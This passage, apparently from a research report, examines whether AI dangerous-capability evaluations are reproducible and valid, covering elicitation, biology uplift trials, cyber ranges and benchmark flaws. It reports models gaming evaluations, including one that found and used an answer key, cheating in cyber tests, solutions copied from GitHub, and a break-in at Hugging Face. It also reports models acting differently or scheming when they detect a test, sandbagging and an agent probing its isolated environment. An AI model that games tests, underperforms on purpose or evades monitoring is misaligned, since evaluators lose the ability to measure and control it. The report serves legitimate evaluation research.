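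The marking probably explains little of the remaining gap. The teams used the same judge, and human reviewers agreed with over 95% of the marks they checked in each team's sample. The teams differed in how the agent communicated with its simulated user, whether some of the office tools were real or imitations, and how long a run could last. They deliberately kept these differences to see the same problem under different conditions, so the study can't show which ones mattered. A third team using the same scenarios and criteria couldn't predict from this study whether its result would be within two runs of the others or 14 away.

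There is less evidence of this kind for dangerous capabilities. In 2024 the American and British institutes both tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, including its biological and cyber capabilities. But MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) quotes a description of the tests as "separate but complementary". Running different tests let the institutes examine more, but it didn't show whether either could reproduce the other's results.

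The third joint exercise included hacking tests. Teams from the UK, the EU and Australia started from the same configuration, with two open models and two public sets of puzzles, and then each team varied different settings. This was an efficient way to study the settings, but it wasn't designed to measure how well the teams agreed.

Seah and colleagues also found faults in the puzzles and the computers that ran them. The instructions for one puzzle called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. On another puzzle, each model failed all ten attempts. The transcripts showed an agent failing to download a file that a person could open in an ordinary web browser, and the evaluators concluded that the fault was probably in the test environment. A second team using the same environment would probably have recorded the same 20 failures, and the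 two teams would have agreed that neither model could solve the puzzle.

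## How much results depend on elicitation

Two teams can also agree on a low score because both elicited the model poorly. The written guidance solves this problem only if a competent newcomer who follows it gets about the same score as an expert. Nobody appears to have tested this directly by giving a newcomer and an expert the same documents and an unfamiliar model. But researchers have measured how much scores change when an evaluator changes one part of the setup, which shows how much a poor choice could lower a newcomer's score.

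Better prompts, tools and harnesses, more attempts, more compute and further training can together make a large difference to results. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites a forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, solved 33% of a set of programming problems with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

### Prompts

In 2023, much of the evidence about elicitation concerned prompt format, such as the finding that changing the answer labels could shift accuracy by about five points. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) repeats another early estimate, that improvements made after training can help as much as training with 5 to 20 times more computing power. Both figures date from when models mostly answered questions or made short attempts at tasks, so they are weak evidence of how large these effects are today.

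Wording still matters, and a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models can tell tests from real use by showing them transcripts of both and asking questions about them. An earlier team had picked five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1 and used the same five for every model. Li and colleagues assembled a pool of 20 and, for each model, had a program try every combination of up to five on a fifth of the transcripts. They checked this method on four models, and it drew out more of the ability in three. For GPT-5.4 the old questions were already about as good, but nobody could have known that without testing.

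A newcomer with no intuition for prompts could run that search of 21,699 combinations, but someone with experience still had to think of 20 sensible questions.

### Harnesses

Starace tested each of five models from three companies in three harnesses, using 139 questions that required web research, file reading and several steps of reasoning. One harness let the model alternate between thinking and acting, another made it write a plan first, and the third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that checked progress. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher in its best harness than in its worst, while the gap for GPT-5.5 was about 6 points.

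The 28-point gap excludes runs that a software fault spoiled. With those runs counted as failures, the gap was 14 points. Some of the gap may also come from the tools, because the simplest harness had a web browser while the other two had a search tool.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, found much smaller effects when they ran three open-weight models on 642 programming tasks, again in three harnesses. Two of the models solved between 95% and 98% of the tasks whichever harness they used. Across all three models, the harness explained only 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded.

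That percentage understates how much harnesses matter. If a model solved 45% of tasks in one harness and 55% in another, the harness would explain only 1% of the variation, because most of it would come from luck and differences between tasks. The two stronger models also had near-perfect scores, which left little room for a better harness to improve them. The overall score of Inkling, the weakest model, varied by 7.5 points across harnesses. On the 51 hardest tasks, it solved 21 in its worst harness and 32 in its best, a difference of 22 percentage points. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities mostly care about tasks near the limit of what a model can do, so Inkling's results are probably the better guide for them.

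The effect also varies between tests. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly different harnesses rank the same models, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Agreement ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing test to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, with wide margins of error.

A newcomer who tries several harnesses on a few tasks and keeps the best could easily pick the wrong one, because scores can vary between identical runs. In one small comparison in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o completed 10 of 15 customer-service tasks in one harness and 6 in another. But when the researchers reran Claude Sonnet 4.6 without changing anything, its total rose from 11 to 13.

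Harnesses also differ in how much computing they use. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that the same model's success rate differed by at most 8 points between harnesses, while the amount of text it processed per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Two such harnesses might look equally good with a large computing budget, but the less efficient one would use up a small budget sooner and make the model look weak.

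The setup that produces the highest score isn't always the best measurement, either, because it may let the model copy answers. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the original SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own software. A gap of that size doesn't by itself show that Claude Code draws out more ability, because copying can change scores by more. Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model with internet access had copied the published solution from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, on 351 of the original tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 are about 16% of the original test's 731 tasks, compared with the 9.5-point gap between the two harnesses.

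### Attempts and computing budget

Models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or parts of longer ones. Evaluators usually cap how many tokens a model can use in one attempt. Until late 2025 the cap seldom mattered, because models tended to get stuck or lose track of the work before they could benefit from a higher one.

AISI and the security firm Irregular found that this had changed, at least for hacking. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (AISI, 2026) reports their tests, which gave older and newer models far larger budgets than usual on private cyber tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and used a tool that condensed the model's earlier work so that the model could keep going. Success rates kept rising, by roughly the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the budget, and they rose more for newer models. Models solved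 about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget increased from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

In July 2026 AISI expressed this in time horizons, the measure METR uses. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, with 2.5 million tokens the best models could complete, with 80% reliability, hacking tasks that take a person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they could complete tasks that take about 14 hours. The larger budget also made progress over the past year look about 60% faster, so a horizon that seemed to double every five months, for example, would be doubling about every three.

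The results for other subjects are more mixed. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They raised inference budgets well above the usual level and let the models submit new answers repeatedly within an attempt. The table shows the average gains in percentage points. The two columns overlap, so they can't be added, and the two HealthBench figures use different scoring scales.

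| Test | Subject | Raising the usual budget | Allowing repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Work on a computer's command line | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Programming | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 0.3 | 14.2 |

Raising the token budget barely improved results on the programming and command-line tests, partly because the usual budgets were already large (up to 16 million and 7 million tokens, respectively). On HealthBench the usual budget was tiny, but raising it didn't help either. The mathematics figure comes from only 12 problems.

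Letting models answer repeatedly raised scores on every test when only the best answer counted, but in real use somebody has to recognise which answer is best. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most of the tests. On HealthBench, models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it wasn't. Whether a dangerous-capability test should include this feedback depends on the threat model. A hacker can often see at once whether an attack has worked, but a novice trying to grow a virus might wait days to find out, and might not learn what went wrong. An evaluator who gave the model instant feedback on the virus task would probably overestimate how much it could help the novice.

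Evaluators also have to choose between one long attempt and many short ones. AISI gives the example of a model that might solve 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. An attacker could split the 50 million tokens into 25 attempts of 2 million each at every task. This would solve about 72% of the tasks if the attempts were independent, but only 5% if the model always succeeded on the same ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting the budget worked best on tests of knowledge and reasoning, and worst on tasks where the model builds on its earlier work in a computer environment.

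Evaluators can't always find a sufficient budget by raising it until the score stops improving. On AISI's set of 71 hacking puzzles, all ten models were still improving at the 50-million limit. A score that has stopped improving can also be misleading, because a time limit or a harness that loses track of earlier work can flatten it. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets" to define how much is enough, but it hasn't yet defined them. Until it does, an evaluator whose scores are still rising can only report a lower bound, as OpenAI's playbook recommends.

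Money is less of an obstacle than it may seem from these numbers. AISI's long runs cost about $10 each on average and never more than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of the 71 puzzles would cost about $3,550 per model, which is probably less than an expert's pay for a week. Longer tasks will cost more. AISI estimates that an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on one that takes a week.

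### Further training and access

An evaluator can also train a model further on examples of the task. *The Elicitation Game* tested this and other methods on models built with hidden abilities that appeared only when the prompt contained a password. The goal was to bring out the abilities without the password. Further training worked best. Showing the model worked examples, or writing the start of its answer for it, did reasonably well, according to the paper's summary. Directly altering the model's internal activity didn't work.

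These researchers had hidden the abilities themselves, so they knew what to look for. An evaluator of a new model lacks that knowledge and may not be able to train the model either. Anyone can train an open-weight model, but training a closed one requires the developer's permission.

Testing a model through ordinary access can also change the result. Claude Fable 5 refuses some science questions because of Anthropic's safeguards, and Anthropic offers an option that passes refused questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI got a score of 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions with this option on, and 55.56% when it counted refusals as failures instead. Neither score exactly measures Fable 5's ability, because the higher one includes Opus 4.8's answers and the lower one counts as failures some questions that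 Fable 5 might have answered correctly without its safeguards. A dangerous-capability evaluator would want a version without the safeguards, because skilled prompting can't fully make up for not having one.

### What AISI's procedure leaves open

AISI spent two months standardising how its teams ran elicitation experiments, then wrote its elicitation protocol in the summer of 2025. It describes elicitation as "part science, part craft" and says methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks.

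The protocol is a checklist. Researchers establish a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a pilot. They keep the questions they use to improve the setup out of the final test. They look for egregious failures, make sure the model can use its tools properly, and try every prompting technique that might help. They also report what didn't work, in a standard format, so that colleagues don't repeat it.

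That last rule could help newcomers a lot, because failed attempts make up much of what experienced people know but seldom publish. A researcher at AISI can look up which harnesses a colleague has already tried on a similar model, but an outsider with the same checklist can't unless AISI shares those records too.

AISI treats the more intuitive and creative parts of elicitation as "evolving norms" and leaves them to a working group. The checklist can include exhausting the prompting techniques, for instance, but a newcomer has to judge when they have done so. Someone also has to decide which attacker the test should represent. A lone amateur might use a chatbot with simple prompts, while a well-funded group could build its own harness and run it for weeks. The same model could reasonably score low in a test that represents the amateur and high in one that represents the group.

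Expert evaluators also skimp on elicitation. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models in its time-horizon study and less on the rest. METR treated the results as reasonable lower bounds, but comparisons between the models partly reflect how much tuning each one received.

### How published studies and company policies handle it

Newcomers also learn by copying published studies, many of which use weak setups. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used a language model to examine 18,574 papers that tested AI on medicine, law, programming, education or scientific reasoning. It compared each paper's model with the best one available at the time, using an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and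 Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year.

The size of that gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers with full text available said when testing took place, and Gringras and Salahshoor estimated the rest. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. The estimated dates may have inflated the larger figure, or people who report dates may choose models more carefully.

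Elicitation was even harder to check. Many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem at length before answering. Of the full papers that tested such models, 21.2% reported whether that mode was on. Yet about half of all the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general. Most of these papers are not dangerous-capability evaluations, and specialist teams usually test the newest models. But a doctor or chemist who moved into evaluation would probably have learned from this literature.

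Developers vary widely in how well their policies justify that their elicitation is thorough enough to match a realistic attacker. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies on this and 64 other criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. On that criterion, OpenAI scored 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft 75%, and five companies zero.

OpenAI's 90% is high for that study, in which no company scored above 34% overall. Developers that have written about elicitation have therefore covered it in more depth than most other parts of risk management. Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written commitments, so a company's score may not reflect how well it elicits capabilities in practice.

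### When the model recognises the test

The model can affect the result if it detects that it is being tested. Researchers call this detection evaluation awareness, and they look for it mainly by asking the model, reading the reasoning it writes while it works, or examining its internal activity.

Li and colleagues measured how well each of 12 models distinguished transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On their scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.8 means that a model shown one transcript of each kind would have an 80% chance of rating the test as more test-like. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best within each of the three companies' model families.

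Even this measurement needed careful elicitation. The results depended on the choice of questions and on which model had produced the real conversations. All the models tended to rate Claude's conversations as more like real use than GPT's or Gemini's, so some mixes of transcripts could change which model scored highest.

A model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted while working. The other two methods come closer to measuring that, and they produce different results. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects results that Anthropic had published. In one behavioural test, Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned that it might be in a test in about 9% of transcripts. When Anthropic's researchers looked inside a model, they found signs that it recognised a test on about 26% of problems in a programming test and 16% in a test of destructive actions,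 compared with under 1% in real conversations. The digest *Evaluation Awareness* reports a figure of about 29% for Claude Mythos Preview on Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests.

The percentages come from different tests, so they don't show a trend, but they suggest that an evaluator who only reads a model's reasoning will miss a lot. In its report on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes the model's awareness as significant and "not always verbalized". *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most of the open-weight models it examined almost never mentioned being tested. The plausibility of the task affected their awareness more than the realism of the scenario, so a newcomer who added convincing details to an odd task might achieve little.

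The problem will probably grow. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* examined the internals of 15 models and found that awareness of being evaluated increased steadily with size. Agents can also investigate their surroundings. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in one of its isolated test environments had identified the institute by name and worked out a timeline of some of its research, despite measures meant to prevent this.

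Tests of behaviour have a serious problem when the model recognises that it is being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, describes an experiment in which a model took more covert actions when researchers removed its reasoning about being tested. In 2025 Anthropic declined to publish full results from a set of tests for blackmail and similar acts on Claude Haiku 4.5, because the model had so often recognised them as tests. The company said it didn't trust the results to represent what the model would do in a real situation (quoted in Willison, 2025).

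Vishwarupe and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a model schemes in 5% of test runs and the limit for release is 10%. If recognising the test lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the model would scheme in 25% of real cases, so it would pass the test despite exceeding the limit in real use.

Capability scores are less affected by whether a model recognizes that it is being tested, because a model that breaks into a computer during a test has shown that it can do so, whether or not it knew about the test. Vishwarupe and colleagues similarly argue that a claim that a model can do something still holds if the model recognized the test, but a claim about how often it will do it may not.

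A model that recognizes it is being tested can still score above or below its real capability. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out which web-research test it was taking, found the answer key and used it. Its score therefore overstated its research ability, although finding the key took some research skill. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations that July. Models can also deliberately perform below their real ability.

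A low score can therefore result from the model recognizing the test, as well as from a poor prompt, harness or budget. The recognition rates above don't show how often this explains a low score, because they measure how often models recognize a test, not how much their scores change as a result. An evaluator who gets a surprisingly low score should probably check the setup first, since it is known to have large effects and is fairly easy to change. If the score stays low, the evaluator may need to train the model further or examine its internals, and many outside evaluators don't have the access to do either.

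### Whether elicitation is becoming routine

Some effective elicitation methods are simple, which is the best evidence that elicitation is becoming routine. McFadyen and colleagues used one harness for all their models and Inspect's standard tool for condensing earlier work. Without tuning the setup for each test, they gained more than 10 points on several. A competent programmer could do the same with the published description and enough money. Li and colleagues turned the choice of questions into a search that a program can run. AISI has also released a tool, optstop, that determines when further runs are no longer worth their cost.

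The most useful elicitation method has changed with the models. A careful manual from mid-2025 could have recommended a limit of 2.5 million tokens for a hacking task, since higher limits had seldom helped. AISI used that limit to estimate progress, but within months it was far too low. Experts' main advantage was that they noticed this and tried something else.

On the harder questions in Starace's experiment, the strongest of the three Claude models gained the most from a better harness. Starace had predicted the opposite, that better models would need less help from the evaluator. Dan and colleagues' two stronger models hardly benefited, but their tasks were ones they could nearly always solve. With a new model, elicitation probably becomes easier on tasks its predecessor found hard, and the difficulty moves to tasks its predecessor couldn't do at all, which matter most for deciding whether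 the new model is more dangerous.

A newcomer with current documents and a large budget could probably get close to an expert's score on hacking puzzles, where success is easy to see and the methods are well known. I expect the gap to be much larger on a long biology task with no clear signal of success, or in the first weeks after the release of a model that works differently from earlier ones.

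Even on familiar tests, evaluators can't assume that settings that worked for one model will work for the next. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test. An evaluator who sees such a drop has to find out whether the new model has lost an ability or the old setup no longer suits it, and can't determine that from instructions based on the previous model.

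## Whether test scores track real danger

Even an evaluator who draws out everything a model can do has only a test score, which matters for safety if higher-scoring models would also give a real attacker more help. Some of the best evidence on this comes from biology, where researchers have compared written tests with what beginners manage to do in a laboratory.

### Beginners answering written questions

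The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) consists of questions about solving practical problems in virology experiments. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialities, as METR (2026) recounts. The model answered alone, so the result did not show how much it would help a beginner who didn't know what to ask.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues studied this in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), using 57 beginners and eight sets of biology problems. Ten beginners from subjects such as English and philosophy answered the written questions, sometimes with several leading models from 2025 and sometimes with only the internet. The other 47 could program, and most did a single coding task under one of the two conditions.

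Access to models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), raising accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. On the VCT, beginners with models scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for beginners without models and 22.2% for experts without models. Beginners with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline.

The models often did better alone than beginners did using them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2% and beginners using models scored 25.3%. Some beginners probably rejected good advice or couldn't tell which of several conflicting answers to trust.

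The comparison with experts may overstate how well the beginners did, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and the beginners had ample time. The results on written questions also come from just ten people. Models made no clear difference on a long virology design problem, where the group without them scored 58.2% and the group with them 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this removed much of the work a model would have saved. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is less reliable than the others. If their explanation is right, the measured benefit of a model depends heavily on what material the comparison group is given.

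### Beginners in a laboratory

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The nonprofit recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They worked in a laboratory without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety classifiers switched off.

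The participants attempted five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The preregistered main measure was whether someone completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so, and five of the 76 without.

The table shows these results beside two of the written tests. The figures for Zhang and colleagues are average scores, while those for Hong and colleagues give the share of people who succeeded.

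| Study | Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | 5.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 10.4% |
| Hong and colleagues | Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Hong and colleagues | All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The trial had too few successes to provide much evidence about small or moderate effects. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

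The trial is much stronger evidence against the large effect that many people expected. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to forecast the results. The median forecast was that 27% of the group with models, or about 21 people, would complete the core tasks, but only four did.

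Models did seem to help with parts of the work. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of those without. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical analysis and estimated that access to models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

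The trial could have missed some obstacles that attackers face and some of the help that models can give. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain their own materials, which would be hard for many attackers. But they had only eight weeks, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. A determined person with a year to practise might get much more from the same model. The results also don't apply directly to trained biologists, who would ask better questions and notice more of the mistakes.

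AISI has reported more positive results for novices. In its internal studies, novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Its trends report gives no success rates for these studies. The link with usage could also arise because keen participants both use the model more and work harder. Hong and colleagues found no such link for growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check.

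### Bad hands or bad advice

In the Active Site trial, more than half of the internet-only group grew cells without a mentor, although this is supposed to be a skill that people learn from one. That result seems to count against the tacit-knowledge argument. A supporter of the argument could still cite the fact that participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show how healthy cells look and how to handle them.

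Part of the problem was that the models often gave incorrect advice. The biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND found this when they analysed participants' conversations with the models, according to *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). Hong and colleagues had already noticed it in the DNA assembly task, where models recommended the wrong materials and wrote incorrect sequences. People with models asked for their first materials sooner than the other group, but they were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

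It matters which explanation is right, because better models can fix bad advice much more easily than poor manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 give more accurate advice, so the 2025 trial may be a poor guide to what a beginner could do now. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) adds that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and warns against relying on attackers' inexperience. SecureBio works on biosecurity and so has an interest in this argument, but the cell-growing result gives it some support.

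Written tests of the same skill can disagree. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports results from two tests of laboratory troubleshooting. Every model tested beat the human average of 40% on 350 virology questions from SecureBio, but none reached the median expert's 42% on 108 open-ended questions about mistakes in published laboratory procedures. A developer that ran only one of these tests could have reported that its models were better or worse than people at troubleshooting experiments, depending on which test it chose.

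The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against directly comparing uplift figures from written tests with those from laboratories. It recommends separate measures for finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure, with results reported for different kinds of user. This advice fits the Active Site results, where models may have helped people get started but been much less useful once an experiment went wrong.

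### Hacking puzzles, simulated networks and a real intrusion

One would expect cyber tests to track real danger more closely than biology tests do, because a model can type the same commands as a human hacker but can't physically do lab work. The standard cyber test is a self-contained puzzle in which the model must find a flaw in one program or break one code. In late 2025, the best models AISI tested solved about half of the puzzles it rated as suitable for an apprentice, up from less than 9% two years earlier. That year AISI also tested the first model that could solve any of its expert-level tasks, which typically call for more than ten years' experience.

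AISI found much weaker performance on a cyber range, a simulated network in which an attacker has to get through several stages. It published results for the first three stages of one nine-stage range. Models were increasingly able to complete the easiest of the three but seldom completed the other two.

The difference arises partly because a long attack succeeds only if every stage does. If an agent has a 60% chance of getting through each of nine stages and can't retry, it has about a 1% chance of completing all nine. At 90% per stage, that rises to about 39%. A fairly ordinary improvement on puzzles could therefore turn an agent that almost never completes an attack into one that often does. Real agents can retry and real stages aren't equally hard, but an evaluator who looked only at completed attacks would still get little warning of that change.

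AISI saw a similar pattern in its tests of self-replication. The best success rate on 11 of these tasks rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in the summer of 2025. Models did better at the early stages, which involve obtaining money and computing power, than at copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access to them.

Less than a year after AISI's range results, OpenAI's models carried out a multi-stage attack on a real company, Hugging Face. According to CSIS's account of the July 2026 break-in, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw, gained higher privileges and moved from system to system. Cyber ranges are meant to simulate steps like these.

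The earlier range results may well have been accurate for the models AISI tested, but they soon became outdated. Someone reassured by low scores on a realistic cyber test in late 2025 would have been too relaxed by the following summer. In biology, by contrast, high written scores overstated what beginners could do with models in the laboratory.

A real incident also has limits as evidence. It shows that the models could do something, but not how reliably, because outsiders don't know how many similar attempts failed. Much of the public account comes from OpenAI's own preliminary description. The models were trying to cheat on a test and had access to a large AI company's computing power. A criminal gang might have less computing power but a better idea of what to steal.

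The danger also depends on defenders, who are missing from a hacking puzzle. After the intrusion, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. CSIS also reports that AI systems in a US government competition found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. If defenders fix flaws faster than attackers find them, a model with a high hacking score may do less damage than expected from its score.

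Open-world evaluations are meant to close the gap by giving models long, messy tasks in real settings. They can reveal problems that nobody thought to put in a simulation, such as a website that has changed or a person who replies with a question. But evaluators can usually do only a few runs, and the next team can't repeat them under the same conditions. Realism is also a hazard in cyber evaluations, as AISI learned when agents with internet access took action against real people. Evaluators have to decide how much of the real world to include, and they rely mostly on judgement to interpret the logs.

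### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

Matching a test to what it is supposed to measure is a common problem across AI. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed language model benchmarks in papers from six leading conferences from 2018 to 2024. They searched 46,114 papers for relevant keywords, used a language model to screen the 2,189 that matched, and had 29 experts read those that passed. The experts kept 445 papers and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

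Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions covered contested ideas such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. At least 27% took some of their questions from conveniently available material. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and only 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure.

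Even expert reviewers found some of this hard to judge. Two of them independently reviewed each of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than the general finding that weak evidence of validity is common.

These figures don't transfer directly to dangerous-capability tests. Bean and colleagues excluded tests that companies had released without formal peer review, and they had no access to private question sets like AISI's. Many dangerous-capability tests are also better than the average benchmark in some respects, since they have expert baselines and start from a particular threat. Bean and colleagues cite Phuong and colleagues' work on dangerous capabilities as an example of how a clear definition can guide the choice of tasks.

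Probably the most important failing for dangerous capabilities is that only 31% of the papers compared their benchmark with anything more realistic. The omission is a minor flaw in a grade-school maths benchmark, because solving the problems is close to the skill itself. But a safety argument based on a virology quiz depends entirely on a link between answering questions and doing harm, and testing even part of that link took a trial with 153 people.

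Bean and colleagues also recommend checking a benchmark against other tests. Its scores should agree with scores on tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and differ from scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both checks to 56 benchmarks. The checks are useful for dangerous capabilities because newer models tend to improve at everything. If virology scores always rise with maths scores, the virology test may measure little beyond general improvement.

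The review comes with a checklist for benchmark designers, so validity is becoming partly codified too. A newcomer could follow its instruction to justify a test's relevance to the real world, but to justify a virology test well, they would still need to know what stops people from making viruses.

### When a test stops ruling anything out

While models scored below experts on biology benchmarks, developers could argue that a model that knew less than a virologist couldn't take a virologist's place, so a low score helped to rule out danger. That argument stopped working once models outscored the experts. But METR points out that a high score doesn't establish danger, since people may be unable to use what the model knows.

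METR has had a related problem with its own time-horizon measure. Researchers calculate a horizon by recording how long people take to do each task and how often a model succeeds, then fitting a curve to the results. A simple version of the curve gives the model's chance of success on a task of length *t* as 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

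The estimate is most reliable when the tasks include some the model usually completes and some it usually fails. Suppose the longest tasks take eight hours, *b* is 1, and two models have true horizons of 20 and 40 hours. The first model would complete about 71% of the eight-hour tasks and the second about 83%, a difference of roughly one success in ten tasks. A single faulty task or undetected case of cheating could hide or reverse that difference.

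METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that the tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, and that leading models could already complete many of them. METR has been building longer tasks, but this is expensive because someone has to do each one to establish how long it takes, and one attempt at a 40-hour task occupies a skilled person for a week. Models may have improved again by the time a test-builder has enough of these tasks.

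Contamination can also raise scores without increasing ability. Bean and colleagues mention that models did noticeably worse on new questions resembling the GSM8K maths problems than on the published ones. More recently, a frontier model copied SWE-bench Pro solutions from GitHub. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a few human participants also recognised questions that somebody had posted online in full, so the researchers stopped collecting data on one benchmark early.

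The usual remedies are fairly easy to write down. Evaluators can keep some questions private and test the model on fresh ones. When OpenAI gave its gpt-oss models a browser for the virology test, it blocked certain websites, used a program to flag possible cheating, and had people review every flagged run.

If models reach the expert baseline on a dangerous-capability test by remembering answers, evaluators lose a test they could still have used to distinguish safe models from dangerous ones, and people may start to ignore high scores. Contamination is therefore a problem even though it makes models look more dangerous than they are, which might seem to be the safer error.

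### What developers do instead

One response is to write harder tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes several from the document that OpenAI published with its newest model. In Bio-Probe, the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, and its predictions are checked against 21 unpublished results from seven academics. EUREKA-Bench measures whether the model can invent new methods in computational biology. A third test, by the company Sequitur Research, measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can complete, using harmless stand-ins for dangerous organisms.

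Using unpublished results is a good way to avoid contamination, but 21 is a small sample. If each had a yes-or-no answer, someone flipping a coin would get at least 14 right about 9% of the time. OpenAI describes all three of these tests as exploratory. Its staff may learn a lot about the model from them, but there is no agreed score above which the company has to act.

OpenAI has also tried to make its questions more like ordinary laboratory work. Its *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks that use raw experimental data. Many existing benchmarks use charts and images that scientists selected for publication, which tend to be clearer than the ambiguous images scientists sometimes see in the laboratory.

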